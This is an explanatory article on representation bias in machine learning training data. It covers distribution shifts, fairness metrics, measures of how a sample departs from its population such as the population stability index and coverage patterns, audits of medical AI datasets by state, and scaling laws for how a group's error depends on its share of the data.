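# Representation bias: models trained on samples that leave out people and places where they are used

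## What an unrepresentative training sample is

A machine learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. An employer's model, for example, might learn from the files of past hires and then score new applicants' CVs. The past examples are almost always a sample that includes some people and places and leaves out others. Representation bias occurs when that sample under-represents part of the population on which the model will later be used. The model may then work worse for the people missing from its examples. Researchers have reported such failures in face analysis, skin cancer diagnosis and object recognition, but in some experiments removing a group from the training data did surprisingly little harm.

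The *target population* is the people or places an organisation will use the model on. A *group share* is the fraction of a dataset or population that belongs to a group. If 500 of a firm's 5,000 personnel records concern people over 50, their share is 10%. If 30% of future applicants are over 50, the records under-represent them by a factor of three. Many of the groups at issue are *protected groups*, which means the law forbids discrimination based on the attribute that defines them, such as sex, age, ethnicity or disability. Region is usually not a protected attribute, but a model can fail people in an under-represented region in the same way.

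Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, say that representation bias occurs when a sample under-represents part of the population and the model then "fails to generalize well for a subset of the use population" (the target population, as defined above). They describe three causes. First, the collectors may sample the wrong population, as when someone applies data from Boston to Indianapolis. Second, they may sample the right population but still include few members of a small group. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, they will make up only 5% of even a perfectly representative sample of those adults. Third, the sampling may be uneven, as when a hospital has data only on patients ill enough to be screened. Hiring data can be uneven in the same way, because a firm has performance ratings only for the applicants it hired.

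One example of an unrepresentative training sample is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs widely used to train image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were significantly worse at recognising some subjects, such as a bridegroom, when the photograph came from India or Pakistan.

Suresh and Guttag's definition combines a cause (too few examples) with an effect (poor performance), but the cause doesn't always produce the effect. A rule learned from one group may also work well for another. It is safer to treat under-representation as a risk and to test separately for poor performance.

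### What "representative" can mean

The obvious remedy is a representative sample, but "representative" has always had more than one meaning. When the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, he promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the term's later history and find that people have used it to mean a proportional match, typicality, inclusiveness and accuracy in general. For training data, the most important meanings are a proportional match, enough cases of every group, and coverage of all the variation in the population.

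A sample can match the population's proportions and still include too few people from a group for a model to learn from. If 3% of a country's workers belong to some ethnic minority, a firm with 1,000 records matches that proportion with thirty minority records, which may be far too few. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains that matching the population protects a model's overall performance but is little guide to its performance in sparsely populated regions of the data. Some researchers therefore set a minimum count. In an example from *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), a medical dataset needs 200 records in every category, so a category with 150 falls short however common or rare it is among real patients.

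Having enough records doesn't guarantee variety either. Two hundred southern records would pass that threshold even if they all came from one graduate intake in one city. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hate speech detector for Portuguese. A random scrape of the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian and would also over-represent people wealthy enough to be online. Adding more posts from Mozambique would fix the national imbalance, but the sample could still over-represent wealthier people.

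Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, report a case where matching the proportions of the source population did not prevent worse results on darker skin. In HAM10000, a standard set of skin lesion images, light skin outnumbers dark skin by about 20 to 1, close to the 22 to 1 they cite for the source population. They trained five image classifiers on it and tested them on 167 images from Bogotá. All five had lower precision and recall for malignant lesions on darker skin. The small number of test images makes the size of the gap uncertain, but because all five models showed a gap, it is harder to attribute to any one design.

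Which kind of sample is better depends on where the model will be used. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, drew two equally large samples from Californian census records and used each to predict income. The first matched the state's shares of age, sex and race. The second over-sampled unusual people to cover the range of variation. Within California, the first sample did better, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the second did better in 41 of the 50 places. Anyone who calls a sample representative therefore needs to say whom it represents and in what respect.

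### Missing records, wrong records and proxies

Under-representation is easy to confuse with inaccurate data. Suppose a firm has recruited only in the north of its country and now wants to screen applicants everywhere. Its records may be accurate, but it has none from the south. A second firm has recruited men and women in equal numbers, but its managers habitually rated women lower than they deserved, so its records cover both groups but are inaccurate.

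The second firm's data has *label bias*, a systematic error in the recorded outcomes of one group. The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict, here the manager's rating. More data will help the first firm but not the second. If managers recorded 30% of good female employees as poor, then ten times as many records from the same managers will have the same error rate. In a hypothetical example from Suresh and Guttag, a medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, and she improves it by adding more female patients. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women too low, but adding more women with human-assigned ratings does not improve it.

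A *proxy* is a feature from which someone can infer a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), which compares the effects of the three faults by experiment, gives the example of names in a resume, which reveal gender. Several features together can also reveal a protected attribute when no single one would. Deleting the column marked "sex" from the second firm's files therefore achieves little, because the low ratings remain and a model can associate them with first names or whatever else in a resume differs between men and women. A proxy needn't cause any error on its own, but errors arise when the labels show a false difference between the groups.

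Real firms can have all of these faults at once. A company that hired few women and also under-rated them needs both more records of women and more accurate ratings, and adding records will not show whether the ratings are accurate.

### Three ways the target population can differ

A sample can also mislead because the world it came from differs from the one where the model will be used. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Here *G* is a person's group, *X* is the model's input features (such as a CV), and *Y* is the outcome (such as whether the person would do the job well).

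In a *composition shift*, only the group shares change. For example, a firm might train its model in a region where 10% of applicants are over 50, then use it at a new office in a region where 40% are. Within each age group, applicants in the two regions have the same mix of CVs and abilities. In symbols, P(*G*) changes while P(*X*, *Y* | *G*) stays fixed. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) set up the first change they study this way in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*.

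In a *prevalence shift*, the positive outcome becomes more or less common within a group, but the features of qualified people, and of unqualified people, stay the same. Suppose a large engineering works closes in the new region, and the share of male applicants who are qualified rises from 30% to 50%. The qualified men's CVs still resemble those of qualified men elsewhere. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, formally define this case as one in which P(*Y* | *G*) may change but P(*X* | *Y*, *G*) may not.

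The same CV should indicate a higher chance of being qualified in the new region, where more male applicants are qualified. Suppose a line on a CV is three times as common among qualified men as among unqualified ones. If 30% of male applicants are qualified, a man with that line has a 56% chance of being qualified (0.3 × 3 / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7)). If 50% are, his chance is 75%. A model trained in the old region will underestimate his chance, but anyone who knows the new percentage can correct the estimate with the same formula.

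Such arithmetic can't correct a *relationship shift*, in which the features change their meaning. A diploma with the same name might stand for three years of supervised practice in one country and a short course in another. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists job titles among the categories whose meaning drifts in this way, and Bergman and colleagues note a word that means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. A model trained on data from only one country can't learn the other meaning, even from a larger sample of that country's data.

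*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) uses other names for these mismatches: demographic shift when group shares change, covariate shift when the distribution of features changes, and concept shift when conditional distributions change.

In practice the shifts occur together, and a fall in accuracy doesn't reveal its cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicted from census data whether people in West Virginia had a job. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, in which case giving them more weight in training could help. It might have kinds of people who are almost absent from West Virginia, who would then need to be surveyed. Or people with the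 same characteristics might have different chances of having a job in the two states, which would require new records from Maryland or features that explain the difference.

### Measuring fairness on a table of applicants

The measures below concern a model's effects on people once it is in use; measuring how far a sample differs from its population is a separate subject. Suppose a firm has used a model to screen 100 men and 50 women, and somehow knows who was actually qualified.

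| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 15 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 30 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 | 3 |
| All accepted | 50 | 18 |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions. The model accepted 50% of the men and 36% of the women, so the gap is 14 percentage points. It doesn't account for who was qualified.

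The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the fraction of qualified applicants whom the model accepted. The model accepted 40 out of 50 qualified men (80%) and 15 out of 20 qualified women (75%), a gap of 5 points. *Equalised odds* is stricter because it requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the fraction of unqualified applicants whom the model accepted. The false positive rate is 20% for men and 10% for women, so the model meets neither requirement.

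A model can satisfy one of these measures and fail another. If the model had accepted one more qualified woman, it would have satisfied equal opportunity but not equalised odds. If it had also accepted three more unqualified women, it would have satisfied equalised odds, but the demographic parity gap would still have been 6 points (50% against 44%) because a larger share of the men were qualified.

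The table also shows how label bias can distort the equal opportunity gap. Suppose managers had wrongly recorded the five rejected but qualified women as unqualified. The records would then show that the model accepted all 15 qualified women, and the equal opportunity gap would appear to favour women. The demographic parity gap would stay at 14 points because it doesn't use outcome records.

### How a good average can hide a failing group

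Developers often report only overall accuracy, the fraction of all cases the model gets right. Suppose the firm that recruited only in the north runs its model on 900 northern and 100 southern applicants. The model decides correctly for 95% of the northerners and 65% of the southerners, which is 855 + 65 = 920 of the 1,000 applicants. The firm sees an accuracy of 92% and has little reason to suspect that the model errs seven times as often on southerners as on northerners.

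Reporting accuracy for each group would expose this case, but it can miss other kinds of unfairness. In the table of applicants, the model was right about 84% of the women and 80% of the men, but a qualified woman was less likely to be accepted than a qualified man. The model was more accurate for women overall because it was good at rejecting unqualified women.

Worse, the firm may never see even the 92%. Developers usually set aside part of their data, the test set, and score the model on it after training. If the original records contain no southerners, the test set has none either, and the model scores 95%. Including a few southerners would hardly help. If they made up 1% of the records, a test set of 500 people would include about five, and a model that is right for 65% of southerners would get all five right roughly 12% of the time. Chasalow and Levy point out that such a test set is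 representative of the original dataset, which may differ greatly from the population that matters.

Public benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare their models, can have the same gap. Suresh and Guttag cite two collections of face images, Adience and IJB-A, in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures. A program that failed on all the pictures of dark-skinned women and no others would have scored 92.6% on Adience and 95.6% on IJB-A. Bergman and colleagues regard poor representation in test data as perhaps a greater problem than poor representation in training data, because it is harder to detect. In their example, developers plan to release a street sign reader in four countries but test it only on American signs. A high score would not show that it works in the United Kingdom, where signs follow a different standard.

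The test set therefore has to come from the target population, with enough people from each group to give a usable estimate, even when the training data cannot. Ceccon and colleagues applied this principle in their experiments, removing up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data but keeping its members in the test set.

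## Measuring how far a sample departs from the population

An organisation can compare its training records with the target population before it trains a model. It needs only a count of the records in each group and matching figures for the population. The comparison shows which groups are underrepresented and by how much.

Banks must wait about a year to see how many new borrowers default, so in the meantime they routinely check whether those borrowers resemble the past customers whose data they used to build their credit models. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the measures banks use for this. Employers face a similar delay, because performance ratings may arrive a year after the hiring decision, and most of the same measures work on personnel records.

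### The representation ratio

Suppose a firm's target population divides into four equal cells: northern men, northern women, southern men and southern women. Half of the firm's training records concern northern men, and 8% concern southern women. The *representation ratio* of a cell is its share of the sample (*s*) divided by its share of the population (*p*).

| Cell | Population share *p* | Sample share *s* | Ratio *s*/*p* | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | (*s* − *p*) ln(*s*/*p*) |
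|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern men | 25% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.347 | 0.173 |
| Northern women | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | −0.045 | 0.011 |
| Southern men | 25% | 22% | 0.88 | −0.028 | 0.004 |
| Southern women | 25% | 8% | 0.32 | −0.091 | 0.194 |
| Sum | | | | 0.183 | 0.382 |

A ratio of 1 means that a cell has its proportional share. Southern women have about a third of theirs, with 80 records out of 1,000 where a proportional sample would have 250. The last two columns contain terms for the formulas below.

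Some clinical trial researchers use the same ratio, with people who have the disease as the population, and call it the participant-to-prevalence ratio. They largely accept values from 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate representation, though Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023) call that range "somewhat ad hoc" in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*. By that standard, northern women and southern men are adequately represented in the example, though northern women only just.

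### Distances between two distributions

A ratio describes one cell, but several other measures combine all the cells into a single number, which makes it easier to compare datasets or follow one over time.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, ½ Σ |*s* − *p*|. In the example the differences are 0.25, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.17, which add up to 0.50, so the distance is 0.25. A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the records would have to move to a different cell for the sample to match the population. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend the complementary measure, the overlap, because people without statistical training can understand it. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each cell, which is 0.75 here.

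*Kullback-Leibler divergence* is Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), the average, over the sample's records, of the logarithm of each record's cell ratio. The divergence of the sample from the population is about 0.18 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping the population and sample gives about 0.20. If the sample had no southern women, their term in the first version would be zero and the total would stay finite, but the second version would be infinite because it divides by their sample share.

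*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems. It takes the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the sample and the population from *M*, the average of the two distributions, and averages them. With base-2 logarithms, the result always lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). In the example it is about 0.07, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is about 0.26. Whitney and colleagues used this distance to track a US collection of medical images from over 40,000 patients as hospitals added to it. They summed only over categories that had people in both distributions. This leaves a completely absent group out of the calculation, so it is safer to check for empty categories first.

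The *population stability index*, the usual measure in credit scoring, is Σ (*s* − *p*) ln(*s*/*p*). It is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, which in the example is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The four-cell sample is well above the 0.25 threshold. Southern women contribute 0.19 of the total and northern men 0.17.

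These totals don't show which groups are missing. Swapping the labels for northern men and southern women in the table would leave every total unchanged. Small groups also have little effect on the totals. If a group makes up 1% of the population but has only one record in a sample of 10,000, its ratio is 0.01. Yet total variation is also only about 0.01, and the stability index is about 0.05, which counts as no substantial change under the rule of thumb. Checking whether a particular group is underrepresented therefore requires looking at its own ratio.

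### Combinations of attributes

Many dataset descriptions give the share of each sex and each region separately. In the example, women make up 28% of the records and southerners 30%, so their ratios are 0.56 and 0.60. Someone who saw only those two ratios would not know that the ratio for southern women is 0.32. The stability index also understates the gap when it is calculated separately for sex and region. It is 0.21 for sex and 0.17 for region, both in the band for a small change, but 0.38 for the four combinations of sex and region.

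Separate figures for each attribute can hide a group's complete absence. A sample of 50% northern men and 50% southern women is balanced by sex and by region but contains no northern women or southern men.

Four cells are easy to check by eye, but real records have many more attributes. With ten attributes of four values each, there are about 9.8 million ways to specify some or all of them. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a method for searching such combinations, which it calls *patterns*. A pattern can leave attributes open, so "southern, either sex" is a pattern and "southern, female" is a more specific one. The *coverage* of a pattern is the number of records that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if that number is below a chosen threshold.

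Suppose the firm has 300 records and sets the threshold at 30. It has 90 southerners and 84 women, so both of those patterns are covered. It has only 24 southern women, so that pattern is uncovered. Asudeh and colleagues call it a *maximal uncovered pattern* because every more general pattern is covered. Listing only the maximal patterns keeps the output short, since a dataset with too few southerners must also have too few southern women, southern men and southern women over 50.

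The same fact speeds up the search. One of their algorithms starts with the most general patterns and works down, skipping everything more specific than an uncovered pattern. Another starts with the most specific patterns and adds up their counts. Even so, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a full list in polynomial time, since the list can be exponentially long.

People still have to choose the attributes and the threshold, and discard patterns that are empty because hardly anyone fits them, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics, and cite survey advice to have 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. They report that their own experiments agreed. A model that learns from hundreds of features may need many more people per subgroup.

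Coverage and proportion can lead to opposite conclusions. If the firm had 10,000 records with the same shares, 800 would be of southern women, far above the threshold, but their ratio would still be 0.32.

### Training a classifier to tell the records apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a test that doesn't require anyone to define cells. The firm takes equal numbers of training records and records from the place of use, labels them 0 and 1 respectively, shuffles them and sets some aside. It trains a classifier on the rest to predict the label, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the records set aside. If the two sources have the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

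In the four-cell example, a classifier that could see only region and sex would tell training records from deployment records with at most 62.5% accuracy. Its best strategy is to guess "training" for every northern man and "deployment" for everyone else, which is right for 50% of the training records and 75% of the deployment records. In general, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance. On 200 held-out records, random guessing would score 62.5% or higher less than once in a thousand tries.

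A classifier that uses whole CVs may find differences that no table of groups would reveal, such as unfamiliar employers or qualifications. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested this and other methods on two standard image datasets, which they altered in various ways. The best detector instead compared the outputs of a model already trained for the task on the original and altered images. The classifier was more useful for identifying what had changed, because it can rank new records by how confidently it assigns them to the new source. A firm could read the fifty top-ranked CVs to see what its training data lacks.

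A classifier that accurately separates old records from new ones doesn't prove that the people are different. If the firm introduced a new application form, the classifier could separate the records perfectly by their layout. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking, in which a new lender checks every potential customer's credit record. This adds one enquiry to each person's file, so everyone appears riskier although nobody's risk has changed.

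The test also misses any change that doesn't affect the features. If a diploma represents different training in two countries but looks the same on a CV, no classifier can detect the resulting change in how features relate to outcomes without outcome data. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents separate tests for changes in the features, in the outcomes, in the features given the outcome, and in the outcomes given the features. Tests that involve outcomes need outcome records from the place where the model is used, which a firm entering a new region doesn't yet have.

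### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose the Data Bias Profile, a short summary of a dataset. It has one measure each for under-representation, label bias and proxies, and an analyst can calculate all three from the dataset alone.

*Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the sample minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the four-cell sample it is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for sex and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for region. Because it compares the groups with each other and not with a population, it can't show on its own that a group is under-represented. If 72% of the people applying for a trade are men, a sample with a value of 0.44 matches that population exactly, and one with a value of zero over-represents women. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that users set an acceptable limit from the group's share of a target population, which requires outside figures.

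The *representation rate*, which Shahbazi and colleagues describe, also compares groups with each other. It is the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest, which gives 8/50 = 0.16 for the four cells. A dataset of 1,000 people needs at least 445 women to reach a rate of 0.8. If women make up 20% of the population, a sample that matches the population cannot reach that rate.

*Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias. The analyst trains a model on the recorded outcomes and examines how well it ranks people. The within-group part of the measure is the probability that a man recorded as good scores higher than a man recorded as poor, minus the same probability for women. The cross-group part is the probability that a man recorded as good scores higher than a woman recorded as poor, minus the probability that a woman recorded as good scores higher than a man recorded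 as poor. The separation difference is the average of the two parts, so values of 0.06 within groups and 0.16 across them would give 0.11.

Wrong labels can make a group harder to sort. If managers gave poor ratings to many women who did good work, women with similar CVs would have contradictory labels, and the model would rank women less reliably. But accurate records can produce the same pattern if women's performance is harder to predict from their CVs, or if fewer women in the data are qualified. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a biased dataset from an accurate record of real differences. A high value is therefore a reason to examine how the managers gave their ratings.

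*Proxy strength* measures how well a classifier can infer the protected attribute from the other features. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect inference. Ceccon and colleagues obtained 0.68 for race in a dataset of US employment records, 0.93 for sex in a dataset of census income records, and 0.998 for sex in a dataset of chest X-rays.

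They tested the profile by adding one fault at a time to seven datasets. In nearly all cases the matching measure rose and the other two stayed roughly level. But in a dataset on reoffending, the separation difference barely moved when they added label bias. The profile handles only attributes with two values, and it has no cut-offs for deciding when a fault is serious. At present its main use is to compare datasets.

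### Choosing the population to compare with

Every ratio and distance above depends on the population figures. For a hiring model, those figures could describe at least three groups: the residents of the area, the people qualified for the job, or the people who apply. In the example, southern women are 25% of the target population and 8% of the records. Suppose the 25% came from a census of residents, and southern women are 16% of qualified workers and 8% of current applicants. The same personnel records then give a ratio of 0.32 against residents, 0.50 against qualified workers and 1.00 against applicants.

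Census figures for residents are the easiest to find, but they include children, retired people and many others who will never apply. Figures for qualified workers are better for judging whether the firm's recruitment reaches the people who could do the job. However, these figures depend on how "qualified" is defined, and a definition that demands an unnecessary certificate will leave out capable people who lack it.

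For a model that screens applications, the target population is the people who will apply while the model is in use. Current applicants represent them well only if recruitment stays the same. A firm that has advertised only in the north will have few southern applicants, and its records may closely match that applicant pool. If it is about to advertise in the south, it should compare its records with a forecast of the new pool, perhaps starting from the population of qualified workers. It could also report the ratios against both qualified workers and current applicants. A low ratio against qualified workers and a ratio near 1 against applicants would suggest that the shortfall arises before anyone applies.

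Whitney and colleagues also had to choose which population to compare their sample with. Their sample was a collection of medical images that hospitals had gathered for research on COVID-19. They compared all the patients in the collection with the 2020 census, and the patients who had COVID-19 with the national count of positive cases. The proportions of men and women were closer in the first comparison than in the second.

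In their review of data representativity, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that it is easier to show that a sample is unrepresentative than to show that it is representative. A clear mismatch with the population on one relevant attribute is enough to rule out representativeness, but a sample that matches on sex, age and region may still differ on education, disability or anything else that nobody measured.

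### Missing attributes and small cells

Often a representation ratio can't be calculated because the published description of the data leaves out the relevant attribute. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 192 datasets used to validate commercial eye-imaging software. The studies reported age for 52% of the datasets, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI and found that about 84% gave no breakdown by ethnicity and 31% gave none by sex.

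Partly missing data can make the comparison just as difficult. Suppose 40% of a firm's records don't state the person's sex, and women make up 28% of the rest. The true share of women could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unlabelled records are men's, to 57%, if they are all women's. The benchmark can be missing data too. More than 40% of the national COVID-19 cases that Whitney and colleagues used had no ethnicity recorded, and they think this probably explains much of the apparent distance between the collection and the national cases.

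An analyst can infer missing attributes from names or addresses, but this introduces errors that may be larger for some groups than others. The classifier test doesn't require protected attributes, but without them it can't be used to link a difference to a particular group.

Small cells make the ratio hard to interpret even when the records are complete. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 500 people will contain five of its members on average. About half of such samples will contain fewer than four or more than six, which puts the ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. A ratio of 0.4 in a cell this small is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong with the sampling, though it still leaves the model with only two examples to learn from.

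Dividing the data more finely also makes the totals noisier. Random samples of 400 people have an average stability index of less than 0.01 when divided into four equal cells and about 0.10 when divided into forty. Under the rule of thumb, the second figure counts as a small change, even though the sampling was perfect. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise the fixed bands for this reason. They also describe another way to interpret the index, which is to simulate many random samples of the same size from the benchmark and check how often their index is at least as high as the observed value. They note that critics object to this approach too, because its results are hard to interpret when samples are very large.

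In one example, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. A standard significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few practitioners would care about half a percentage point. The stability index for this change is about 0.0001. A significance test indicates whether a difference is likely to be real, but an analyst needs a ratio or distance to judge its size.

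### An audit of medical AI by state

Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, identified 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that had trained image-based diagnostic models on US patients, and examined where those patients came from. In 56 of the studies, they could trace at least one group of patients to a particular state. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania was next with five, and 34 states did not appear in any.

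Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reports that 71% of the traceable studies used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those states.

The published table gives only counts, but these can be compared with each state's share of the population. Massachusetts accounts for 20% of the 75 state appearances and had 2.1% of the US population in 2020, a ratio of about 9.5. California's ratio is about 2.5. Texas appears once and had 8.8% of the population, a ratio of about 0.15. These ratios are rough because a study of 100 patients counts as much as one of 10,000, and because the table leaves out the 18 studies that used only multi-state groups. Those studies may have included patients from some of the 34 states missing from the table.

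*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found a similar concentration in a more recent count by country. Of 164 studies that reported where their patients lived, 29% drew them from China, 19% from the United States, and none from a low-income country.

The count by state is good evidence that developers used a narrow set of sources, but not that the models failed in Texas. Stanford HAI says that the research did not find bad outcomes. Kaushal and colleagues argue that geography correlates with diet, climate and exposure to chemicals, any of which might affect a diagnosis. These differences presumably matter more for some tasks than for others. A model that detects broken wrists may transfer between states more easily than one that estimates the risk of heart disease.

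### Why a gap in the data may or may not cause errors

UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *Training Data Tell Us a Lot About Whom Health AI Tools* (2025) argues that nobody can expect a health tool to work well for people who are grossly under-represented in its training data. A buyer who can't test the tool can reasonably assume this, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will perform. When Ceccon and colleagues removed a disadvantaged group from the training data entirely, the equal opportunity gap changed little in most of their tests.

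Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which two gaps in the same data had different effects. The models classified points in a picture as cat or background. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the models drew the cat's outline straight across the gap and missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with under 5% overall. When the experimenters removed the training points from a patch that did not help define the outline, the models did only about 4 percentage points worse there than elsewhere.

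A hiring model also has a boundary between the applicants it accepts and those it rejects. Missing southern records may do little harm if the same qualities separate good and poor candidates in both regions, because the model can learn the boundary from the northern records. They will do more harm if the boundary is in a different place for southerners, even though the representation ratio for southern women is 0.32 in both cases.

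Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, test whether a group's share of the training data matters for a given task. They train a model repeatedly, varying the group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of records and the frequency of the disease constant, and plot the model's performance on each group against that share. When they predicted diabetes and cardiovascular disease with data from a Dutch health study, the plots suggested that better representation by age might narrow the gaps in performance, but gaps by sex and education appeared unrelated to representation. The method only works if the dataset already has enough members of the group to train and test on, so it can't help a firm with no southern records.

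Such a firm has to collect some outcomes from the new population. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that it start by finding the correct answers for the records their classifier most confidently assigns to the new source, then check the model's predictions against those answers. An employer could do this by giving a work trial to the applicants whose CVs least resemble its training records, including some the model would reject.

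## Theory: how error in a group depends on its share of the data

A model's *risk* is its average loss on new cases, where the loss is a penalty for each error. If every wrong decision costs 1 and every right one costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The risk in a whole population is the average of the risks in its groups, with each group counted in proportion to its share:

R = γ₁R₁ + γ₂R₂ + …

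Here γ is a group's share of the target population, and R with a number is the risk within that group. For the firm that recruited only in the north, the overall error rate of 8% is 0.9 × 5% for northerners plus 0.1 × 35% for southerners. Halving the southern error rate would lower the total by 1.75 points, slightly less than the 1.8 points gained by cutting the northern rate from 5% to 3%.

Standard training minimizes average loss on the training records. This average weights each group's loss by the group's share of the sample, so an under-represented group counts for less than its share of the population.

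### Why a small group has little influence

Suppose a model must predict the same number for everyone. The correct number is 0 for northerners and 1 for southerners, and the loss is the squared error. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the southerners' share of the records. If that share is 10%, the model predicts 0.1, and the loss is 0.01 for northerners and 0.81 for southerners. If the share is 50%, the loss is 0.25 for both groups. Collecting ten times as many records with the same shares would not change these losses.

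Real models are less rigid, but the same thing happens whenever one model can't fit both groups. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses linear regression on a mixture of two groups. As the minority's share of the training sample falls, the fitted model moves closer to the relationship between features and outcome in the majority group.

A more flexible model could answer 0 for northerners and 1 for southerners if its features reveal the region, but it may learn the southern pattern slowly. Many models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that most reduces the average loss. If a feature matters for only 10% of the records, only those records contribute to the adjustments that would make use of it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training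 can produce "stereotypical" models that neglect features specific to the minority. It also derives a minimum amount of extra training needed to go beyond such a model.

A model can be less accurate for a small group even when the features mean the same thing for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that noisy features flatten a fitted line, which pulls predictions towards the population average. Suppose northerners have an average skill of 60 and southerners 70, and half the variation in test scores is noise. If southerners are 10% of the records, the overall average is 61. The model will underestimate southerners by 4.5 points on average and overestimate northerners by only 0.5, because northerners largely determine the overall average.

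### A scaling law for group risk

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's risk depends on the number of training records:

group risk ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own records can reduce, and the second is the error that records from any group can reduce. The exponents p and q set how quickly the two terms shrink, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

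A hiring example shows why there are two data terms. Suppose experience and education raise performance ratings by the same amounts in both regions, but southern managers give everyone a few extra points. Records from either region help to estimate the effects of experience and education, but only southern records help to estimate the extra points. For linear regression with d features, Rolf and colleagues find that the error from imperfect estimates has one part equal to 1/n_g and another of roughly d/n, both as multiples of the random variation in the outcome. With 20 features and 10,000 records, 100 of them southern, estimating the extra points contributes 0.01 and estimating all 20 shared effects contributes about 0.002.

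In some cases one of the terms disappears. If a firm trains a separate model for each region, records from other regions can't reduce a region's error, so τ² is 0. If region is irrelevant to the prediction and the model ignores it, σ² is 0.

The table below gives the risk for p = q = 0.5, τ² = 1, δ = 0.05 and a total of 10,000 records.

| Records from the group | Risk if σ² = 1 | Risk if σ² = 0 |
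|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With σ² = 1 and 100 records from the group, the three terms are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05. With 1,000 records, the first term falls to about 0.03. With σ² = 0, the group's own share makes no difference, so how much a low representation ratio matters depends on σ².

The formula also implies that collecting more data from a group can lower its risk more than collecting far more data from other groups. When a group has 100 records, 100 more from that group lower its risk by about 0.029, while 10,000 more from other groups lower it by about 0.003.

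The law can't be used for a group with no records, because its first term becomes infinite when n_g is 0, whereas a real model's error rate on that group is still finite. Rolf and colleagues assume the law only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 records in their fits.

### The best sample for the whole population

Under the scaling law, sampling each group in proportion to its population share does not generally maximise overall accuracy, and neither does neglecting small groups. Rolf and colleagues prove that if σ² and the exponents are equal across groups, the sample that minimises *population* risk gives small groups more records than their population share would.

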